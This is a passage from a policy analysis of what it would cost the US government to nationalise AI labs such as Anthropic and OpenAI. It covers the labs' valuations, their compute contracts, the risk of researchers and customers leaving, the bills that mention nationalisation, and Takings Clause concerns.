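| $110 (1 December 2026) | $2.0 trillion | 2.2 | $100 billion |
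| $83 (November sale) | $1.5 trillion | 1.7 | $75 billion |
| Half the November price | $750 billion | 0.8 | $38 billion |
| A tenth of the November price | $150 billion | 0.2 | $7.5 billion |

To get the shareholders' consent, a buyer would have to offer more than the market price. Even at $83 a share, the interest would exceed the company's revenue, which was $17 billion in the third quarter, or $68 billion annualised. Investors pay so much because they expect rapid growth. The investment newsletter *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) estimates the ten-year return for someone who bought at $2 trillion. If revenue reaches only $82 billion next year, the return is 2.2 to 4.5 per cent a year, less than the government pays to borrow. If it reaches $193 billion, the return is 11.4 to 13.9 per cent. A public owner that slowed releases for safety, or charged less, would earn less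 than either estimate.

OpenAI is harder to value because it is still private. Its latest target valuation is $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes. Private trades in July implied valuations of $908 billion for OpenAI and $1.2 trillion for Anthropic, but hardly anyone would sell Anthropic shares at that price (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI*). At the December share price and OpenAI's target, buying the two labs would cost about $3.25 trillion, or 3.6 years of defence spending.

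If the government took over a lab after a market collapse, it might owe the owners almost nothing. In 2008 the Federal Reserve rescued the insurer AIG with a loan of up to $85 billion and took almost 80 per cent of its shares. A large shareholder sued, and in 2015 a judge found that the Federal Reserve had no authority to take the shares but awarded no damages, because AIG would have gone bankrupt without the loan. An appeals court later threw the claim out on other grounds. The government could not reduce what it owes by announcing a takeover to drive down a lab's value, since courts generally disregard changes in value that the taking itself causes.

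A lab would be expensive to run even if the government bought it at a low price. Cape Fear Advisors reports that Anthropic rents computing from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month under an agreement lasting until May 2029. A buyer who kept that agreement from December 2026 would pay $37.5 billion over its remaining 30 months, a quarter of the price in the table's last row. Anthropic's agreements with Google and Amazon are larger.

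### What could leave

Compensation buys the company, but much of its value lies in people and contracts.

| What the state would want | What it would acquire | What could leave |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A complete copy | Nothing at first, but the copy soon falls behind newer models |
| Researchers | Their employment contracts | Anyone who resigns |
| Computing | Mostly rental agreements, in Anthropic's case | Capacity whose owner ends the agreement |
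| Foreign customers | Contracts and accounts | Customers who do not trust the American government with their data |

The weights are the easiest part to take. They fit on a thumb drive, as the think tank FAI points out in *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026). They also lose value quickly. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a report for investors, puts the half-life of a lead on AI benchmarks at six to 12 months. At that rate, between a sixty-fourth and an eighth of the lead remains after three years, about as long as Britain took to pass its 1977 Act. PitchBook expects the cost of switching suppliers to hold customers for longer than a benchmark lead does. A new owner would therefore get more lasting value from the customers than from the weights.

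Researchers could leave for a competitor at once, because California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, does not enforce contracts that forbid it. A purchase could make leaving easier. If 1,000 researchers each held shares worth $20 million, the government would have to pay them $20 billion in cash, and they would then lose nothing by resigning. It could offer them bonuses to stay, but these would come on top of the purchase price and would have to compete with offers from Google or Meta.

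Suppliers might also become less helpful. Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC, bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares in November. Buying them out would end their financial interest in Anthropic's success, and Google and Microsoft sell rival models. The government could use the Defense Production Act to make at least the American suppliers fill the lab's orders for chips and computing first.

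Customers abroad would have their own reason to leave, because after the export controls of June 2026 a lab owned by the American government could hardly promise not to cut them off again. Lockheed stayed with Rolls-Royce because the TriStar needed the RB211, but most AI customers can send their requests to another model. A determined customer can switch quickly. By mid-June, less than four months after its break with Anthropic, the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off the company's models, according to Fortune (2026).

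### Bills that mention nationalisation

At least one American bill would have officials study nationalising AI, though none would simply nationalise a lab. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced that September, would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The programme's tasks would include drawing up options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", in case superintelligence seemed likely to arise. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed people at most tasks, work on its own for long periods, and possibly modify itself in ways that escape human control.

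Senator Marsha Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages published in March 2026, includes a programme with the same name. FAI objects that the draft directs the Department of Energy to study nationalising AI labs. Her office's official summary, *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, describes the testing programme but does not mention nationalisation. A study would not give the government power to take anything, and Congress would still have to pass a second law and provide the money.

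The testing powers would have more immediate effect. Under both proposals, a developer would have to hand over its code, training data and weights if the department asked, and could not release a model until it complied. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would fine violators at least $1 million a day. FAI warns that handing over weights would give foreign spies another place to steal them from, and notes that in July 2025 hackers broke into the Kansas City plant that makes most of the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons. A nationalised lab would create the same risk if it moved its weights onto government systems.

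Regulation needs an act of Congress too, but it can start sooner. Under Blackburn's draft, the department would have 90 days from enactment to set up the programme and 360 days to recommend permanent rules. FAI complains that the draft provides no extra money for this. A House draft by Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte would authorise $100 million a year for a federal centre on AI standards, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Interest on a $1.5 trillion purchase would come to about that much every half day.

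Passing a law to nationalise a company may take as long as passing one to regulate it. Britain took about three years to go from a critical review of its defence pricing rules to the Defence Reform Act, and about as long to go from the 1974 promise to the 1977 nationalisation. It could act on Rolls-Royce in two weeks because the company had already failed. President Wilson could act within days because Congress had given him the power the year before.

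Regulation can also raise problems under the Takings Clause. In December 2025 Elon Musk's xAI sued to block a California law that requires developers to publish information about their training data. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, warns that rules forcing developers to reveal trade secrets to the public could violate the Constitution. The risk is smaller if a regulator inspects the secrets confidentially, but the regulator then has to protect them.
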